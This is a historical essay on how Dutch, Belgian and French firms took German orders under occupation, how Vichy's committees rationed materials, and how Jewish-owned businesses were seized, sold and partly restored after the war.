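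On the same day, Winkelman forbade employers to close their businesses, even temporarily, or to cut the working week below 36 hours. The measure made sense socially, since registered unemployment had risen from 211,000 to 325,000 in a month. But a defence supplier now couldn't make its usual product or lay off its workers. Even on the shortest permitted week, it would owe three-quarters of its usual wage bill and have nothing to sell. De Jong concludes that such firms could avoid severe financial trouble only by ignoring the ban on military work.

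### The Schrötter protocol

The German army's armaments inspectorate, the Rüstungsinspektion, forced a decision on whether Dutch firms would accept German contracts. Its first head in The Hague, Lieutenant Colonel von Schrötter, arrived on 24 May, two days before Reich Commissioner Seyss-Inquart. His superior, General Georg Thomas, wanted the army to control Dutch industry before a civilian administration could. Schrötter reported to Berlin that most owners had been willing to cooperate until Winkelman told them to refuse.

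Hirschfeld supported the refusal and urged the metal industrialists to obey Winkelman. He cited the 1937 instructions so forcefully that Schrötter took them for a law. On 1 June Schrötter summoned Hirschfeld and the leading industrialists, including M.H. Damme of the engineering company Werkspoor, who chaired the metal employers' association, and G.A. Kessler of the steelmaker Hoogovens. Schrötter threatened to replace uncooperative directors with German commissioners and hinted at personal consequences, but they still refused.

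Two days later Schrötter offered a compromise. The yards would finish the warships' hulls, and the state arms works would mount the guns. He gave the association until the next afternoon to accept. On 4 June Hirschfeld and a colleague protested to Seyss-Inquart, who rejected their appeal to the Hague Regulations. Damme and Kessler then accepted the protocol for the industry under written protest. The last British troops had just left Dunkirk, and French defeat looked likely.

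Schrötter had gone further than his orders allowed. On 6 June Thomas reprimanded him in front of 23 other officers, reminding him that Hitler wanted Dutch industry brought in without breaking the Hague Convention. Thomas ruled out compelling anyone to make war material and forbade Schrötter to appoint commissioners. The industrialists could not have known this. Houwink ten Cate also doubts that the Germans would have accepted a refusal, because Seyss-Inquart had sided with Schrötter. On 11 June the head of Hitler's chancellery, Hans Lammers, approved the use of commissioners after all.

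The next day Seyss-Inquart told Winkelman to withdraw his instructions or become a prisoner of war. Winkelman withdrew them, including those to private industry, and declared publicly that he was responsible only for demobilisation. The Germans quietly removed him about two weeks later.

De Jong contrasts a steadfast Winkelman with officials and industrialists who mostly favoured adapting. Houwink ten Cate disagrees, with good reason. Winkelman himself had sent the whole country back to work and let defence work continue in the first week, while Hirschfeld and the largest metal firms resisted Schrötter until 4 June. Still, Hirschfeld was following Winkelman's orders, and the firms' refusal lasted less than two weeks.

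### Hirschfeld and the German order offices

After Winkelman's removal and France's defeat, Hirschfeld made employment his priority. His department told the *rijksbureaus*, the state offices under its authority, to cooperate as far as possible with German orders. Klemann, in *Economie en totale oorlog* (2004), puts unemployment in June 1940 at 740,000, more than at any time in the Depression. His figure is much higher than the number registered in May because he bases it on an unemployment rate of 26 percent among trade union members. One of Hirschfeld's senior officials had warned that shortages of raw materials threatened some 40 percent of national production and could put one worker in three out of a job.

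In mid-May a senior German officer had also threatened that Germany would find work for any Dutchmen whom the Netherlands could not employ. Hirschfeld's department knew that Germany had deported Belgian workers in the First World War. Its reasoning was therefore close to Galopin's, but it gave less weight to food and more to jobs.

Two German bodies placed orders with Dutch firms. The Rüstungsinspektion dealt with arms production. Seyss-Inquart, who wanted to win the Dutch over and did not want army officers in Berlin running the Dutch economy, set up a rival office, later called the Zentralauftragstelle, or central order office. It found orders that factories in Germany could not handle and passed them on to Dutch firms. Many were for civilian goods, or for goods with no obvious military use, which a manager could accept more easily than an order for a submarine. But German factories that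 no longer had to make civilian goods could make weapons instead, and from September 1943 the armaments minister Albert Speer moved civilian production to the occupied countries for this purpose.

### Jaffa

Jaffa, a machine factory in Utrecht with about 300 workers, was one of the firms that had few options in 1940. After the Depression, debts made up more than 70 percent of its balance sheet of 2.9 million guilders. It was also about 850,000 guilders behind in writing off old machinery, 50,000 more than its equity, so its debts would have exceeded its assets if it had valued its machines honestly. Government orders connected with mobilisation brought it back into profit in 1939, but they lapsed in May 1940. Jaffa needed to dismiss part of its staff, but Winkelman's decree prevented this.

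Klemann argues that the directors could avoid bankruptcy only by working for the enemy, and that every realist expected Germany to dominate Europe for decades. He cites the former prime minister Colijn, who wrote in 1940 that Germany might decide the country's fate until the end of the century. Joggli Meihuizen replies in *Repliek* (2004) that others expected a much shorter occupation. Schepers, who had helped to work out how business should respond to military orders, later testified that "we" had imagined an occupation of about eight years. But eight years was still long enough to ruin a firm in Jaffa's position.

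Meihuizen also reports that, according to the public prosecutor, Jaffa's director, W.H. Cos, later worked for the Germans on a fairly large scale through Wilton-Fijenoord and Werkspoor, and supplied the steering gear for 60 minesweepers. The work was plainly military. The prosecution dropped the case against him in 1949.

Cos, like other leading industrialists, said he had stayed at his post and worked for the Germans to keep the enemy out of the firm, the staff employed and the machines intact. A lawyer speaking for sixteen large metal companies said in 1946 that the Dutch people would have suffered infinitely more if managers had stepped aside. Meihuizen mainly objects that nobody ever proved this, whereas the benefit to Germany was usually undeniable. Jaffa's accounts explain why it took its first German order, but they are weaker evidence of why it took later ones, because by then the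 firm had income again and the Germans were winning less often.

### Output under the occupation

The slump of May 1940 was short. Klemann's *Did the German Occupation (1940–1945) Ruin Dutch Industry?* (2008) uses new estimates for 1938–1948 to show that industrial production did not fall until after 1941. The first year and a half of the occupation was the best period for the economy in a decade. Earlier historians had written almost entirely of plunder and decline.

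A review in *Bijdragen en Mededelingen betreffende de Geschiedenis der Nederlanden. Deel 119* (2004) welcomed Klemann's earlier estimates of wartime national income but questioned some of his calculations. It also warned that national accounts are designed for a free market, which the occupied Netherlands did not have. This objection counts more against exact totals than against the finding that factories stayed busy.

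Meihuizen reports that more than half of Dutch industry was working for Germany by the spring of 1944. Firms cut off from overseas trade could hardly have kept busy without German orders. Unlike Jaffa earlier, most firms in 1941 did not face imminent bankruptcy if they refused German work, but they could not have refused it and continued to prosper.

### Were the firms in a prisoner's dilemma?

Klemann argues that Dutch firms gave in quickly because almost all of them were small or medium-sized family companies, whose directors felt responsible for their staff and had little overview of the wider economy. When builders hesitated to continue work on airfields, the Germans told them that another contractor would do it. Klemann compares each firm's position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than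 if they had cooperated.

Klemann gives no numbers, but an example with two competing builders, A and B, can illustrate the argument. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's, on a scale from 4 (the firm's best outcome) to 1 (its worst).

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A accepts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refuses, A gets 3 by refusing too, but 4 by accepting, because it wins the whole contract. If B accepts, A gets 1 by refusing, because it loses its business to B, and 2 by accepting. A therefore accepts in either case, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, although they could have had 3 if they had trusted each other to refuse. A binding agreement would solve the problem, but Klemann thinks that so many competing firms could not have made one, and that the employers' associations were too weak to impose it.

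Meihuizen rejects the comparison in a single sentence, writing that employers faced moral dilemmas but were not in the position of the prisoner in game theory. He adds that courts almost never accepted German pressure or the force of circumstances as an excuse. The courts' position does not refute Klemann's point about competition, because a court can hold a man responsible for a choice that his rivals made hard to avoid. It does weaken Klemann's further conclusion that the firms "took no voluntary decision". Players in a prisoner's dilemma do choose, and each could choose differently, though he would be worse off.

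A better objection concerns the 3 in the table. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the firms themselves were better off when all refused than when all accepted. This is doubtful commercially, since few other customers were left and Klemann's own figures show that the early occupation years were good ones. If the Germans had responded to a joint refusal by seizing firms or deporting workers, refusing together might have been the worst outcome. In either case the builders would have had no reason to want an agreement, and the harm from their acceptance would have fallen mainly on others, including the Allied soldiers whom the airfields were meant to stop. Klemann's comparison fits managers who disliked helping Germany, or feared a later trial, and who accepted mainly because a rival would otherwise take the work. There were such managers, and Klemann credits Meihuizen himself with discovering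 that employers struggled with moral and legal objections before they gave in.

Belgium offers a test, because its industries were organised in different ways. Klemann, drawing on Nefors, notes that textiles were the only Belgian industry made up of independent family firms, as in the Netherlands, and that textile owners also competed eagerly for German orders. Heavy industry, with its few holding companies, mostly kept to Galopin's common line. This supports Klemann, but the politics of Flemish mill owners and their shortage of raw materials could also explain the contrast. Heavy industry still worked for Germany, and coordination mainly affected which orders firms took and how they shared them.

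Competition explains the conduct of the Dutch metal industry, including the shipyards, less well than that of the airfield builders. The industry had few large companies, and the same men sat on many of their boards. In late May, most of these companies jointly refused military orders, with backing from Winkelman and Hirschfeld. Wilton-Fijenoord had gone back to work early, but the others did not rush to follow. According to De Jong, it was the only firm at the meeting of 1 June that had done so. The others gave way three days after the meeting, when Schrötter had threatened all of them at once and Seyss-Inquart had rejected their appeal.

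## Vichy's organisation committees and German orders

Within two months of the armistice, a law of 16 August 1940 provided for a compulsory organisation committee in each French industry, with authority over all its firms. Dutch builders had no organisation that could bind them to a common line, and the Galopin Committee could rely only on its members' economic weight. The French committees collected statistics, drew up production programmes, and acquired and shared out raw materials. The car industry got the first one in September, under François Lehideux, who had managed Renault until August. There were about fifteen by the end of the year and more than 200 by the spring of 1944. Their functions varied considerably, but broadly each committee supervised one industry and dealt with the French and German authorities on its behalf (Vinen 2009, *The French Coal Industry During The Occupation*).

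A second law, of 10 September, created the central office for the allocation of industrial products, or OCRPI from its French initials. The OCRPI took over the first stage of rationing, deciding how much steel, coal or rubber each industry would receive. The industry's committee then divided that share among its firms.

The Archives nationales' *Industrie ; Direction générale de l'énergie et des matières premières* (1977), a guide to the records of the coal section, describes how the office worked. It ranked the needs of the state, firms and consumers by usefulness and urgency. It had fifteen sections, each headed by an official called an allocator, and most sections handled a single group of materials. Allocators could order a producer to sell to a particular buyer and a buyer to use a particular supplier. They could also forbid the use of a material in certain products, and they had to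 track each material through every stage of manufacture to its final use. At least on paper, ordinary trade in these goods ended.

### From a German order to a delivery of steel

Suppose the French engineering firm in the earlier example, which sells machine tools to a company in Stuttgart for 2,000,000 francs, needs 60 tonnes of steel to make them. The German company finds the firm itself or goes through one of the German economic offices in France, and the two companies agree on a price. The contract is then supposed to go to the French authorities, because Vichy wanted no deal with Germany to go ahead without its consent.

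The firm next reports its needs to its committee, which adds up its members' claims and asks the OCRPI for, say, 5,000 tonnes. The iron and steel section weighs this against the claims of other industries and grants 3,000. If the committee gives members with German orders all of the 2,000 tonnes they asked for, only 1,000 remain for the other members, who asked for 3,000. The firm gets its full 60 tonnes, while a competitor that asked for the same amount to make the same machines for French workshops gets 20. Finally, the allocator names the steelworks that must supply the firm. The firm applies separately for its coal.

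The quantities above are invented, but Radtke-Delacor, in *Die »gelenkte Wirtschaft« in Frankreich*, found that firms working for German customers did have priority for raw materials and energy. Even Perrier, a mineral water company, benefited. Before the war it had sold 90 percent of its output abroad. In 1943–1944 it sold two-thirds to the Germans and so obtained electricity and transport, according to Joly (2007), in *L'économie de la zone non occupée 1940-1942*.

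### Where the Germans could intervene

The Germans chose which firms to approach and threatened those that hesitated, but they could also steer a whole industry through the OCRPI. They had taken a leading part in setting it up, and each section included a German official with a veto. A French government commissioner also had a veto, so either side could block an allocation. The Germans could therefore leave a civilian manufacturer short of steel without sending it an order or threatening it.

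The German authorities had less direct control over how a committee divided materials among its firms. In *Les comités d'organisation et l'économie dirigée de Vichy*, a review of a conference volume on the committees, Beltran (2006) repeats the historian Michel Margairaz's point that the committees acted after the Germans had made their decisions. By the time a committee met to share out steel, the OCRPI had already fixed the quantity and might have restricted its use.

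This arrangement suited the Germans, who had few staff. Radtke-Delacor counts about 1,500 German administrators for an occupied zone of more than 20 million people. Only Denmark had fewer per inhabitant. Elmar Michel, who ran the economic department of the German military administration in Paris, explained in a Berlin newspaper in April 1942 that working through French offices reduced the need for German specialists. It also made the French government visibly responsible for harsh measures.

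The OCRPI covered both zones from the start because Vichy wanted to preserve the country's unity. Radtke-Delacor argues that rationing prevented a collapse of supplies to French civilians but also allowed Germany to exploit the unoccupied zone systematically. The coal-mining departments of Nord and Pas-de-Calais stayed outside the system, under German agencies, until March 1942.

German planners came to admire the system. Officials from Berlin who visited the OCRPI in March 1944 found it "almost painful" to see that France had already removed many faults that Germany was still struggling with. In Paris, Wilhelm Weniger, the German commissioner who worked with the OCRPI, had been able to apply German rationing methods without the rivalries between ministries that hindered them in Berlin.

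### What Vichy hoped to gain

Vichy hoped to obtain something in exchange by making every contract depend on its consent, a policy known as the *politique des contreparties*. According to Lemmes, its short-term aims were to protect machines and workers from requisition, keep the economy running and limit German purchases of French companies. Its long-term aims were a favourable place in Hitler's Europe and a more modern French industry that had learned from German technology.

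Historians disagree about whether the committees served this policy from the beginning. The usual view is that the minister of industrial production, René Belin, improvised the law of 16 August to assert French sovereignty before the Germans could impose their own organisation. Brunet argues in *The New Industrial Order* that French officials in Paris had already put almost every part of the law into effect during July, with explicit German approval. He says they were responding to German economics minister Walther Funk's plans for an integrated Europe under German leadership, and wanted above all to join the French and German coal and steel industries. Beltran concludes from the conference papers that the Germans imposed the OCRPI, but that the committees owed more to French reasoning than to German models, even if the occupier influenced them.

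Brunet's chronology is a strong objection to the story of defiance. But we can infer little about French motives from German approval, because French officials in occupied Paris could hardly have reorganised industry without it, whatever they wanted. Radtke-Delacor also reports serious early conflicts between the committees and German offices, which resented the committees' wide powers. Brunet's fuller study, *The new industrial order* (2014), concentrates on steel, where a merger of French and German interests was easier to imagine than in most other industries. His evidence shows that the committees' founders expected to work with Germany, but it is less clear that this was their main purpose in industries with little to offer the Germans.

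Vichy's desire to modernise industry was more than an excuse for collaboration. In February 1941 several young managers and officials with links to the Banque Worms, a private bank, entered the government of Admiral François Darlan. Pierre Pucheu took charge of industrial policy, and Jacques Barnaud became delegate for economic relations with Germany. They wanted experts to reorganise French industry without interference from parliament, which conflicted with Pétain's official call for a return to the land. The German ambassador, Otto Abetz, reported in April that they favoured integration into a German-led Europe because they considered it economically useful. After the war, French planners kept using some of Vichy's institutions. Vagge (2024), in *Varieties of Organised Capitalism*, traces how these bodies helped the postwar state direct private industry, especially steel.

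Jean Bichelonne's political position is harder to classify. He became minister of industrial production in April 1942 and later negotiated an agreement with Albert Speer on keeping workers in French factories. Radtke-Delacor rejects former Vichy officials' portrayal of him as a brilliant technician with no understanding of politics. The German embassy considered him a sincere supporter of the head of government, Pierre Laval, and he stayed in office until the liberation, long after more opportunistic colleagues had left. He also believed that only an authoritarian state could run the kind of economy he wanted.

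### Why the concessions did not come

Vichy had some bargaining power because the Germans depended on French administrators. In February 1942 Michel told the ministries in Berlin that his department no longer had enough staff for its growing duties. Barnaud persuaded Hermann Göring, who ran Germany's Four-Year Plan for the economy, not to have French church bells melted down, arguing that it would cause too much resentment.

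But such successes were rare, and Germany gave up little in this one. By early 1942, according to Radtke-Delacor, the Germans were discussing a return for French deliveries only if it would indirectly benefit their own war economy. In August Göring told the heads of the occupation administrations what he understood by French collaboration: "if they deliver until they themselves can do no more". Kenneth Mouré, reviewing Joly's volume, concludes that Vichy obtained only the concessions the Germans were already prepared to make.

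French firms had weakened Vichy's bargaining position by dealing with the Germans directly. Ministers could not demand much in return for approving a contract that both parties had already agreed. They could still refuse, but that would have denied work to French employees and offended the Germans.

### Aluminium for German aircraft

Some of these direct contacts began before either law existed. In July 1940 French firms offered to supply aluminium to German aircraft makers, and in August they signed contracts. France's southern zone had the bauxite from which aluminium is made, but no German garrisons that could take over a plant. Under Galopin's definition, aluminium might have counted as a raw material rather than a weapon, but an aircraft maker in the summer of 1940 would have used it mainly to build warplanes.

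Silk manufacturers in Lyon, also in the unoccupied zone, looked for German contracts that August. They needed customers because the war had cut them off from their suppliers in the Far East, and the new border between the zones had cut them off from their main market in Paris. Radtke-Delacor describes that summer as a time of hesitation for the Germans, who had not expected to control France so soon. The firms that approached them therefore sought business before the occupier had built its system of exploitation.

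Lemmes finds that many large companies established contact with German firms or officials that summer without waiting for instructions from Vichy. Sometimes the Germans initiated contact, and sometimes French managers did, occasionally by reviving a prewar connection. Both sides then pressed Vichy to approve what they had agreed, and it often did. Vichy also took up the aluminium trade itself, with Barnaud negotiating supplies for Germany.

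Employers also had domestic reasons to welcome Vichy. Many still resented the strikes of 1936 and the social laws of the Popular Front, the left-wing coalition that governed France that year, and they were pleased to see the labour movement excluded from power. They were more divided about the committees, which promised order in their industries but also brought state direction and pressure to rationalise.

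### Who ran the committees

Beltran puts the number of committee leaders at about 2,000. France had about 3.5 million businesses in 1938, counting shops and craftsmen, so at most one in 1,750 could have had its own head on a committee. The leaders were mainly prominent prewar employers, joined in some industries by state engineers and by officials from the supervising ministries.

Large firms had the advantage in industries that a few companies already dominated. The steel committee's four original members all came from large firms, though none from the three largest. Brunet describes the committees' leaders as a new group of technocratic managers rather than the old owners. They were willing to oversee production for Germany as long as it benefited French steel companies. Lemmes notes that medium-sized firms could also play an important part in industries made up of many smaller businesses.

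Small firms had the least influence. They were less able to bargain with the state or buy scarce materials on the black market, and a committee run by their larger competitors might decide how much material they received. Some committees also helped to seize Jewish-owned businesses, including well-known furniture stores.

The committees also needed a large administration. The industry ministry and its dependent bodies employed 29,937 people in September 1944, of whom 13,200 worked for the committees and 8,800 for the OCRPI. Officials needed businessmen who knew the factories. An official could reject a committee's figures for the steel its members required, but he would have struggled to produce better figures himself.

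### Control or cover?

All this administration gave Vichy little control over business. Margairaz and Rousso (1992), in *Vichy, la guerre et les entreprises*, conclude that economic circumstances and German controls affected firms far more than any constraint Vichy imposed. In June 1941 the Banque de France reported complaints from businessmen in the unoccupied zone that excessive regulation was paralysing production and driving trade underground. Evasion was common. Case files on breaches of the coal rules fill 29 of the 90 numbered items in the coal section's surviving records, although some of the cases date from after the war.

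A manufacturer who needed steel had to deal with the OCRPI unless he could buy on the black market. The rationing system constrained him most if he wanted to work for French customers, but it helped him fill any German orders he accepted. Vichy's regulations could therefore influence what a factory made even when Vichy's ministers had little say over the contract.

Vichy's approval let managers present German contracts as patriotic, and Lemmes thinks it also discouraged refusals. Most firms probably did not need this encouragement. Belgian and Dutch companies took German orders without a government at home urging them to, though Galopin's doctrine gave the Belgians similar encouragement from a private source.

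The difference between the two French zones also suggests that Vichy's encouragement was not decisive. In 1943 the south produced 28 percent of French industrial output but only 7 percent of the industrial goods delivered to Germany. Per unit of output, northern industry delivered about five times as much. Firms in both zones had the same government and committees, but German troops had only recently occupied the south. The north also had more of the industries Germany wanted, which must explain part of the gap. But if Vichy's support had been the main reason firms accepted German orders, the south, where Vichy had governed most freely, should have delivered far more.

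## Profit from the seizure of Jewish-owned businesses

Businesses in the occupied countries could also profit without selling anything to Germany. From the autumn of 1940, the German occupiers, and in France also the Vichy government, drove Jews out of the economy by selling or closing their businesses. This policy, known as Aryanization, put shops and workshops on the market at low prices, removed competitors and created thousands of paid posts for administrators.

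Much of the evidence comes from official inquiries of the late 1990s. The French prime minister set up the Mission Mattéoli in February 1997 to measure the seizures and find out who had profited. Belgium had a similar inquiry, the Buysse commission. According to JCFA, a Jerusalem research centre, the Dutch commission under the former minister Jos van Kemenade began with the narrower task of looking for Dutch Jews' money in foreign bank accounts.

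### From registration to a blocked account

*Aryanisation économique et restitutions* (Prost, Skoutelsky and Étienne 2000), the Mattéoli mission's volume on businesses, traces how Jewish-owned businesses were seized in occupied France. German ordinances of September and October 1940 required Jewish owners to declare their businesses by 31 October and to put a yellow notice in the window. A company counted as Jewish if it had a Jewish manager or if Jews made up more than a third of its board.

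The Germans or the prefects then appointed a provisional administrator, who replaced the yellow notice with a red one, drew up an inventory and took charge. He answered to the authorities, not the owner. German instructions of 12 November gave him four weeks to report on his progress. He could encourage the owner to sell to a non-Jew, or sell the firm himself, which the Germans expected to be the usual method. In trades with too many businesses, he could close the firm and sell its stock.

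At first the owners received the proceeds. In February 1941 the German commander in Rouen denied a rumour that the money would go into blocked accounts. Two months later a German ordinance barred owners from using the proceeds, and at the end of 1941 the authorities stopped approving the allowances that some administrators had been paying them.

The Vichy government did not object to excluding Jews from the economy, but it did not want the Germans to run the process. It feared that whole branches of industry would fall into German hands, and it wanted to decide which firms to close. In March 1941 it created a General Commissariat for Jewish Questions, and a law of 22 July 1941 extended Aryanization to the unoccupied zone. The law covered businesses, shares and buildings, except the owners' homes. The justice minister, Joseph Barthélemy, signed it but objected that it gave some French citizens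 weaker property rights than foreigners living in France, an objection that the laws barring Jews from public office had not met.

Under the new law, the administrator first paid the firm's debts. The Commissariat took 10 percent of the rest for its expenses, and the remainder went into an account in the owner's name at the Caisse des dépôts, a public financial institution. The owner could not draw on it. In the occupied zone the Germans still had to approve administrators and any sale worth more than 200,000 francs.

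### German trustee companies in Belgium and the Netherlands

The Belgian secretaries-general refused to issue the first anti-Jewish decrees because the constitution did not allow discrimination by race or religion, so the German military administration issued them itself on 28 October 1940. The Buysse commission (officially the Studiecommissie joodse goederen) reports in *De oorlogsperiode* that owners declared 7,729 businesses.

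In Belgium, a German-controlled trustee company, the Brüsseler Treuhandgesellschaft, supervised Jewish-owned businesses. Because the Germans had founded it under Belgian law, it could manage property but not legally dispose of it, though it sometimes did so anyway. Belgian courts also refused to sanction forced sales of real estate. Closing a business was easier than selling it, and the Germans thought only 200 to 300 of the firms worth keeping. In the spring of 1942 they ordered more than 6,000 others to go into "voluntary" liquidation within weeks. If a firm's stock sold for more than 20,000 francs, the money usually went into a blocked account at the Société française de Banque et de Dépôts, which the occupier controlled.

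In the Netherlands, a decree of 22 October 1940 required owners of Jewish businesses to register with the Wirtschaftsprüfstelle, a German office in The Hague. From March 1941, according to the war-archive portal Oorlogsbronnen, this office could replace owners with trustees, who decided whether to sell or dissolve the business. A Berlin trustee company, Omnia, carried out the dissolutions. The Jewish businesses funded their own Aryanization through monthly payments from their accounts.

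### An electrical wholesaler in the Loiret

Prost and colleagues reconstruct the sale of an electrical wholesaler in the Loiret, the department around Orléans. Its administrator was president of the local employers' association. A young man offered 150,000 francs, but the administrator suspected him of acting for the Jewish owner and in August 1941 chose a local buyer who offered 50,000. The German command agreed.

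The Commissariat ordered an inquiry, heard a complaint from a rejected bidder and insisted on sealed bids. A Parisian offered 80,000 francs. The local buyer, who had previously offered 50,000, bid 81,150 and won. Prost and colleagues call this an obvious fraud.

The bids are the best guide to what the business was worth. The winner paid 54 percent of the young man's offer, although someone trying to save the firm for its owner might have been willing to pay more than the market price. In what seems to be the same case, the parties signed the deed in March 1942 and the Germans approved it that summer. A year after the signing, the notary tried to pay in the balance of more than 100,000 francs, but the administrator had not closed his accounts. The notary still held the money at the liberation.

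Most of the seized businesses were small. A Polish-born craftsman in the rue de Turenne in Paris made women's clothing at home and had declared a profit of 26,469 francs in 1940. The administrator of his business put three sewing machines up for auction, although the man had written that one belonged to his wife and another to an acquaintance. He had also asked to keep his own, since he had no other way to earn a living and one of his children was seriously ill. The auction in January 1942 raised 12,300 francs, less than the 14,000 he owed in tax. The Germans later deported him, and he died at Majdanek.

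### Sales and closures

French officials opened about 50,000 files on businesses and buildings, for a Jewish population of about 330,000. In the occupied zone, 58 percent of the cases were still unfinished in June 1944, while about 18,000 had ended in a sale, closure or change of status. Closures were especially common in clothing and shoes. Four out of five buildings in the Paris region remained unsold.

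Jewish business owners, mainly tailors, could give up their businesses and become homeworkers for a non-Jewish firm. Many hoped this change of status would protect them. An official at the Paris police prefecture said in March 1942 that the aim was to prepare "a mousetrap". The homeworkers were among the first victims of the mass arrests of 16 July 1942.

Belgium has the clearest figures. Of the 7,729 declared businesses, the Germans had liquidated about 6,430, or 83 percent, by the end of the occupation. Another 637 were under administrators and close to collapse. Owners had sold 268 to non-Jews, often fictitiously, and 391 firms had avoided the measures by declaring that no Jewish directors or shareholders remained.

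The available figures for the Netherlands mostly cover plans and orders. The Germans registered 20,690 businesses, most of them small, according to the Zachor Foundation's *Jewish businesses in occupied Netherlands registered*. A German planning document, EHRI's *Letter of the Security Police’s Commander in Chief*, proposed transferring only 1,000 to 1,500 of them and liquidating the rest. Omnia received about 16,000 orders to dissolve businesses, but these orders do not prove that the businesses closed.

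The same document valued the Dutch businesses at 700 million to one billion guilders, including money that customers owed them. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nazis in Holland Taking Over Jewish Property Valued at $270,000,000* reported at the time that the German-controlled press had announced a total of 150 million. The two estimates may not have covered the same assets, but the gap is large enough to suggest that official valuations were very low.

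### Who gained

France had 7,834 administrators. They usually earned little from a single small firm. When a workshop was worth almost nothing, the Commissariat paid a flat fee of 300 or 500 francs. But many ran ten or twenty businesses, and one seems to have had more than 300. Some also stole. One in the Hérault kept a small butcher's shop open for thirteen months, pocketed 45,000 francs in profits and fled. Others refused payment, or returned the business to a grateful owner at the liberation.

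JTA's *France protected Vichy officials who profited from Jewish assets* (1998) cites a newspaper report that some administrators also received 10 percent of the sale price. The law reserved the same percentage for the Commissariat, so the newspaper may have confused the two.

In Belgium most administrators were Germans, who earned 250 to 800 marks a month or more. The trustee company charged Jewish and enemy-owned firms at least 3 million francs a month to manage them and paid only 400,000 of this to its staff. The Buysse commission concluded that the surplus probably helped finance the German war effort.

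Buyers gained from low prices. Belgian valuers took the average of a firm's asset value and a value based on its earnings, and the Germans then often cut this average by a third, or even two-fifths, because there were few bidders. A firm with assets of 600,000 francs and an earnings value of 400,000 would be valued at 500,000, and a cut of two-fifths would reduce the price to 300,000, half the value of its assets.

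In France the Commissariat often refused low offers, partly because cheap sales would reduce the value of other people's property. Its staff did not always follow this practice. Émile Terroine, the scientist who took over its Lyon office after the liberation, found that a friend of its deputy director had paid 41,000 francs for a business worth a million.

Competitors could gain even if they bought nothing. The organisation committees proposed administrators and pushed for closures, since fewer shops meant less competition when goods were scarce. In October 1942 the committee for commerce wrote that liquidation should be "the rule, sale the exception". The Commissariat preferred to sell, because it aimed to remove Jewish owners, not to help their rivals. It stopped one administrator, the president of a drapers' trade association, who had arranged his own replacement so that he could buy a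 cloth shop for 10,000 francs when someone else had offered 50,000. In Belgium the sewing machine company Pfaff collected 222 machines from 55 closed workshops, for about 1,090 francs each.

In France, a sale of real estate needed a notary's deed, and some notaries asked for money in advance. But many delayed, and some advised clients not to buy, because they feared that a later government would cancel the sales. By June 1944 notaries were holding 1.3 billion francs from the sales. The French state property office took a 2 percent commission on the Jewish-owned shares it sold and used the commission to pay bonuses. About 856 million francs from these share sales went towards a fine of one billion francs that the Germans had imposed on the Jews of the occupied zone. In Belgium, owners paid the trustee company, not the banks, half a percent a year for the management of their blocked accounts.

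German companies bought less than might be expected. By March 1944 they had taken over 34 Jewish-owned firms in Belgium for a total of 35 million francs. Some manufacturers in Germany also wrote to the occupation authorities in The Hague, asking for shares in Aryanized Dutch firms or to become their administrators.

### Keeping firms out of German hands

Because Vichy feared German takeovers, French buyers could argue that their purchases were patriotic, since the Germans could not take over a business that already had a French owner. The argument has some force for large companies. In Belgium, the Germans generally meant the biggest Jewish firms to go to German buyers, and a local purchaser might have prevented this.

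The argument that French takeovers kept Jewish-owned businesses out of German hands is unconvincing for the great majority of them, because German companies had no interest in a tailor's workshop or a shoe shop. Even in Belgium, where German officials controlled the whole process, fewer than one in 200 declared businesses passed to Germans. Closing a firm also kept it from the Germans, but saved nothing for France. In the unoccupied zone, Vichy's own law put the businesses up for sale. When a wholesaler in the Loiret was sold, the rival bidders were apparently all French, and the German command was content with a French buyer at a third of the highest offer.

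Some buyers protected the owner. The Jewish owners of a large shoe shop in Nice turned it into a joint-stock company in the summer of 1941 and transferred their shares to non-Jews, one of whom became manager. The Commissariat sent an administrator to seal the shop but missed the legal deadline for challenging the transfer. The manager, who was probably working with the owners, got the shop back in March 1944. To prevent such arrangements, officials asked buyers for baptismal certificates and questioned their lenders.

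Buyers' behavior after the liberation is better evidence of their motives than what they said, because someone who had bought a business to protect it had no reason to keep it. But in September 1944 an association of French buyers told its members that the time had come to defend their "acquired rights".

### A freer choice than German orders

Auctions of Jewish-owned businesses in France drew few bidders. Many people hesitated because they doubted that a purchase would remain valid, especially from 1943, when Germany seemed likely to lose. Nothing suggests that those who stayed away suffered for it, whereas a manufacturer who refused a German order could lose his coal, machines or workers.

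Some participants had less choice. The Mattéoli mission's *Rapport général* describes how Aryanization drew in whole professions, willingly or not. The Germans forced Dirickx Frères, a Brussels company with 25 branches, to take over the leather stocks of about 80 Jewish businesses. In France, nobody compelled unemployed or bombed-out people to buy Aryanized businesses, but some had no other way to set up in business because opening a new one required a permit.

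Buying a seized business also did much more direct harm than filling German orders. Those orders cost taxpayers and savers small amounts each, and a supplier could tell himself that his goods were not weapons. Someone who bought a Jewish-owned business for half its value gained the other half at the expense of a particular family, sometimes one he knew. Administrators were occasionally neighbours or competitors of the people they replaced.

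Most of the victims in the Netherlands were Dutch citizens, whereas foreigners made up 44 percent of the Jews registered in France and 93 percent in Belgium. Recent immigrants with little French and no connections had the least chance of delaying a sale or finding a friendly buyer.

### Restitution

The Allies had declared the seizures void in January 1943, and French ordinances repeated the principle. In the first months after the liberation, restitution depended heavily on local officials. In Lyon, Terroine froze each administrator's bank accounts until every firm the administrator had run confirmed a settlement. Much less happened in the north, where most of the businesses had been. Buyers resisted restitution, and in January 1945 the government dissolved their association and the administrators' association.

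The Mattéoli mission reported in April 2000 that owners or their heirs had recovered 90 to 95 percent of the seized property (Insurance Journal, 2000). The large number of unfinished sales must have helped. But the figure also covers homes, securities and bank accounts, and Prost and colleagues describe their own estimate as precarious. A closed workshop could not reopen if its machines were gone and its owner was dead. The mission recommended that the state and the banks pay about $350 million to a memorial foundation in place of unreturned assets.

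Restitution was less successful in Belgium, where the Buysse commission's *Final evaluation, conclusions and proposals* finds that it was nearly complete only for diamonds. Most of the money in blocked accounts went back to its owners or their banks, but compensation for war damage was limited to citizens, so only about 7 percent of the prewar Jewish population could apply. Firms that asked for their wartime management fees back got nothing, because the office that wound up the trustee company did not pay the German state's debts. A law of December 2001 finally allowed claims for unreturned assets, for one year.

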